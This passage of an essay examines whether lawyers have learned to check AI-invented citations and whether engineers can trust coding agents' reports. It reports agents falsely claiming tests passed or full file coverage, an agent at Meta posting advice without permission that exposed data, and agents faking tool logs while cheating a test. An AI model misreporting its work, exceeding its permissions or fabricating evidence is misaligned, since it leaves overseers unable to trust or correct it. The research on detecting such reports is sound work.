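Most of the penalties are modest. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who wrote that "Ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse". He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but granted part of his motion. Charlotin told AFP that lawyers caught this way lose their credibility but sometimes still win because they were right on the merits. New York judge Linda Kevins pointed out in January that invented cases also waste the opponent's money and the court's time, and can damage the reputation of the judges they name.

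In November 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery dealt with a lawyer who should have been unusually well prepared, since he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, identifies the case as *Leiske v. Kidd*. After someone pointed out that quotations in his brief did not exist, the lawyer only deleted the quotation marks, so the corrected brief still misdescribed what the cases said. The court made him pay $2,500 himself and did not penalize the firm.

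The cases he cited were real, so looking up their names would not have exposed the problem. His correction also made the remaining errors harder to find, because anyone can search a decision for an exact quotation, but to catch a false paraphrase someone has to read the decision and understand it. Brinsa notes that somebody still had to compare the cited decisions with the argument, which was harder than changing the punctuation.

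Other lawyers have repeated the error when trying to correct it. Masnick's *ai hallucinations* reports that in June, lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, replaced a brief that cited fake cases with one that cited more of them. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes an appeal in which the opening brief cited six nonexistent cases. After the other side exposed them, the lawyer's next papers cited more, and so did a reply brief that admitted "a serious error". The filings contained 23 fake citations in all.

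These lawyers knew that their own filing contained false material, and they still didn't check the replacement properly. Knowing only that chatbots sometimes make things up is a much weaker reason to check.

### Whether the profession has learned

Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that lawyers keep submitting such filings despite judges' standing orders on AI, formal ethics opinions and courses. But the record contains only lawyers who failed to catch the errors. A lawyer who read about *Mata*, looked up every citation and deleted two invented ones would not appear in it.

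The number of recorded cases depends on at least three other quantities:

recorded cases = filings written with AI × share with invented material × share that a court notices and writes about

Suppose lawyers write 10,000 filings with AI in one year, 1% contain an invented case, and courts notice half of those. The database gains 50 entries. The next year they write 20,000 such filings, only 0.5% contain an invented case, and courts notice three-quarters. The database gains 75 entries, although the error rate has halved.

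Use has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Detection has probably improved too, since judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for and have software to help. Charlotin, for example, has built an automatic reference checker. Nobody knows how many filings have been checked, so the share with invented material is unknown.

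The fall during 2026 is just as hard to interpret. Charlotin told Robert that it is largely due to better models and tools. If he is right, lawyers could be checking no more than before and have fewer invented cases to catch. The errors may also have changed. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes a federal appeals court as saying in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes or statements of law". Courts are likely to miss more of these, so the count could fall without filings becoming more accurate.

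Most of the cases in the database involve people representing themselves, Hicks reports. They have no law license to lose and may never have heard of *Mata*. Even a professional may not realize she is relying on a chatbot. The Guardian, as quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), reports that a senior English prosecutor cited a made-up case to the High Court. The newspaper understands that the reference came from an AI response to an internet search.

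It is not always clear whether AI was involved. On 4 December 2026, Nebraska's Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer said that nobody had used generative AI to write that part, but she couldn't explain where the cases came from. The court struck out the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel. It did not decide how the citations had got into the brief. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that an AI incident tracker nevertheless listed the case as an AI failure. Charlotin's database generally requires a court to have found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, with some exceptions.

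Charlotin started his database to see whether hallucinations were a problem for the courts, and he has concluded that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. That seems fair given how many filings courts receive. Checking every citation in a random sample of lawyers' filings from each year since 2018 would be a better test of whether lawyers have learned. The sample would include filings that nobody had challenged, and the years before chatbots would show how often lawyers cited nonexistent cases without them.

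The evidence so far suggests that most lawyers know the danger, but some who know it still don't check. Punishment may also teach little, because so few of the people who take the risk are punished. In the puzzle experiments, the people who improved had been paid and told immediately whether each answer was right. A lawyer who files an invented case that nobody notices saves time by not checking and gets no feedback about the mistake.

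### Work that only the agent saw

Anyone can check what ChatGPT says about a court decision by looking the decision up, but engineers increasingly have to judge claims about events that no person saw. These claims come from *agents*, language models that use tools to take actions over many steps and report on them. A coding agent may edit thirty files, run a series of tests and finish with the message "Done, and the tests pass." That message is equally plausible whether the agent ran all the tests, half of them or none, so knowing the subject helps the engineer less than usual. To judge the claim, she needs a record of which tests ran, on which version of the program and with what result.

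A 2026 incident at Meta shows that people can act on an AI agent's advice before anyone tests it. An employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used an AI agent to analyze it. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that the agent posted an answer without permission. An employee acted on the advice, and for about two hours engineers could see large amounts of company and user data that they were not authorized to access. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level. A company spokesperson told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled" (*A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta*, 2026).

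Two safeguards failed here. The engineer who started the agent had no chance to review its answer before others saw it, and the person who applied the advice evidently didn't check first how it would affect access to the data. Forum readers would normally assume that a colleague who posts technical advice has tried it or has other grounds for it, but this advice could have been posted without anyone having such grounds.

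### How often agents misreport their work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and three or more in 57.

Few of the analyzed problems were pure inventions. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the person who needed it had received nothing. Another agent cut a checking program's output to one line, which listed 236 files checked and no fixes applied, and then reported "All clean". That line showed only that the check had run, and a later check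 found an error.

Correcting such claims took users an average of 4.3 further messages. The agents spent an average of nearly 13 minutes on the extra work, although the median was under six. The sessions all came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, so the figures may not hold inside companies.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. Of the 16,118 problems found, about 23% involved an agent misreporting its own work. That share rose over time, while the overall rate of problems fell. False reports therefore did not fall as much as other faults, such as bad code, though they did not necessarily become more frequent. When the conversation showed a problem being resolved, the agent had corrected itself unprompted in only 3% of cases. The study couldn't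 count false reports that developers believed, or problems they fixed without saying so.

In a controlled test, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files and report how they had done it. Each model could take in a whole set at once, so the task was feasible. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

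| Share of runs | Covered every file | Admitted gaps | Left gaps unmentioned | Falsely claimed full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

Across all the models, agents covered every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in 409. Even if every agent that covered all the files said so, a claim of full coverage would be true less than half the time:

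366 ÷ (366 + 409) = 0.47

The false claims also hid defects that the researchers had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58% of these defects, while agents that had covered everything missed 32%. Agents that admitted gaps missed 77%, but their users knew that the review was unfinished.

These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday work, because Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be long and demanding after simpler ones failed to produce the behavior. Developers' own tests can show much lower rates. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's published safety assessment, reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries for Claude Fable 5, down from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet Fable 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 39 of 100 file reviews, so honesty on one kind of task evidently doesn't guarantee honesty on another. Newer models may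 do better, but an engineer would need figures for work like her own.

Training may explain why models keep hiding gaps in their reviews. A grader who sees only the final message may prefer "I reviewed all the files" to "I reviewed most of them", just as ordinary tests reward a model for guessing instead of admitting it doesn't know. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI had tried to correct this in an earlier model by giving it impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. In their own test, the later GPT-5.6 models still hid or denied the gap in 94% of incomplete reviews.

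### How closely people review agents

Engineers might become better reviewers as they gain experience with agents. Anthropic studied this in users of Claude Code, its coding agent. According to jc-aiwiki, new users let every action be approved automatically in about 20% of their work, compared with more than 40% for people who had used the agent at least 750 times. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, at a rate of about 9% instead of 5%.

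This looks like a change of method more than a loss of attention. New users approve each step before it happens, while experienced ones let the agent work and step in when something seems wrong. Some may prefer fewer interruptions, since Claude Code then required approval for every action by default, as Anthropic points out in the text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Watching for trouble works when there is something to see, such as an agent editing the wrong file, but a false statement that the tests passed gives no visible sign of a problem.

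Having a person approve every step isn't necessarily safer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic didn't tell them what it was measuring, and only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among people who had already seen 50 or more requests.

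The company was arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people perform badly. The testers were also not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. Still, the decline within a session is a familiar effect of repeatedly asking people the same question when the answer is nearly always yes.

Users were much more critical when Claude Code showed them a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. A user may reject a plan with no mistakes in it because she wanted something different. But plans come up less often than permission requests, and an engineer can compare a plan with what she asked for. Permission requests and plans both come before the work, so these figures don't measure how carefully people read the report afterwards.

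### Citation checks and attached records

A lawyer can catch an invented case by looking it up, however convincing it sounds. The Free Law Project, a charity that publishes American court records, offers free tools for this. Some courts now demand such checks, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a court rule requiring verification that the authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited". It is easy to automate the check that a case exists, but not the check that it is cited accurately, because a real case cited for something it doesn't say will pass the search, as Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns. The brief in *Leiske v. Kidd* would also have passed once the quotation marks were removed.

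Lawyers who use specialist research software still need to read the case. The law library cites a 2025 study in which AI research tools that retrieve real legal documents still hallucinated in 17 to 33% of answers. Newer versions may have improved, but they would have to improve a great deal before a lawyer could safely sign without checking their answers.

A log or test result attached to each claim in an agent's report serves the same purpose as a citation. With it, an engineer could quickly catch an agent that claimed to have run a test but hadn't. But a record, like a citation, can be real and still not support the claim. The 225 tests did pass, but they couldn't show that the work had reached the right place. Yang and colleagues therefore want the agent to state, for each claim, which version it tested, under what conditions, and what remains unchecked. If the agent that reported "All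 clean" had shown the line it relied on, an engineer could have seen that the line contained no verdict.

Software can do much of this comparison. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports along with the records of the work and asked it to find unfaithful claims. They then built a more detailed checker, FaithDetector, which runs on the same model and looks for the kinds of error they had identified.

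| | Simple request | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| False or unsupported claims flagged | 60% | 87% |
| Sound claims flagged | 4% | 2% |
| AUC | 0.78 | 0.92 |

The last row follows from the other two, as it did for Readers A, B and C. Most people in the earlier experiments scored around 0.6 when they had little besides the answer and its explanation. The comparison is loose because here a machine judged different material, but the records seem to give a checker information that the wording doesn't. Nobody has yet tested whether engineers make better decisions when they receive reports with the evidence attached.

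The evidence also has to come from a source the agent can't alter. When the cases ChatGPT had supplied were questioned, the lawyers in *Mata* responded with copies of opinions that ChatGPT had also written. An agent could similarly fabricate entries in its own log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of agents that had broken into another company's systems while trying to cheat on a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool use. An engineer can avoid relying on such a log by rerunning the tests on a separate system that the agent can't alter before she approves the work.
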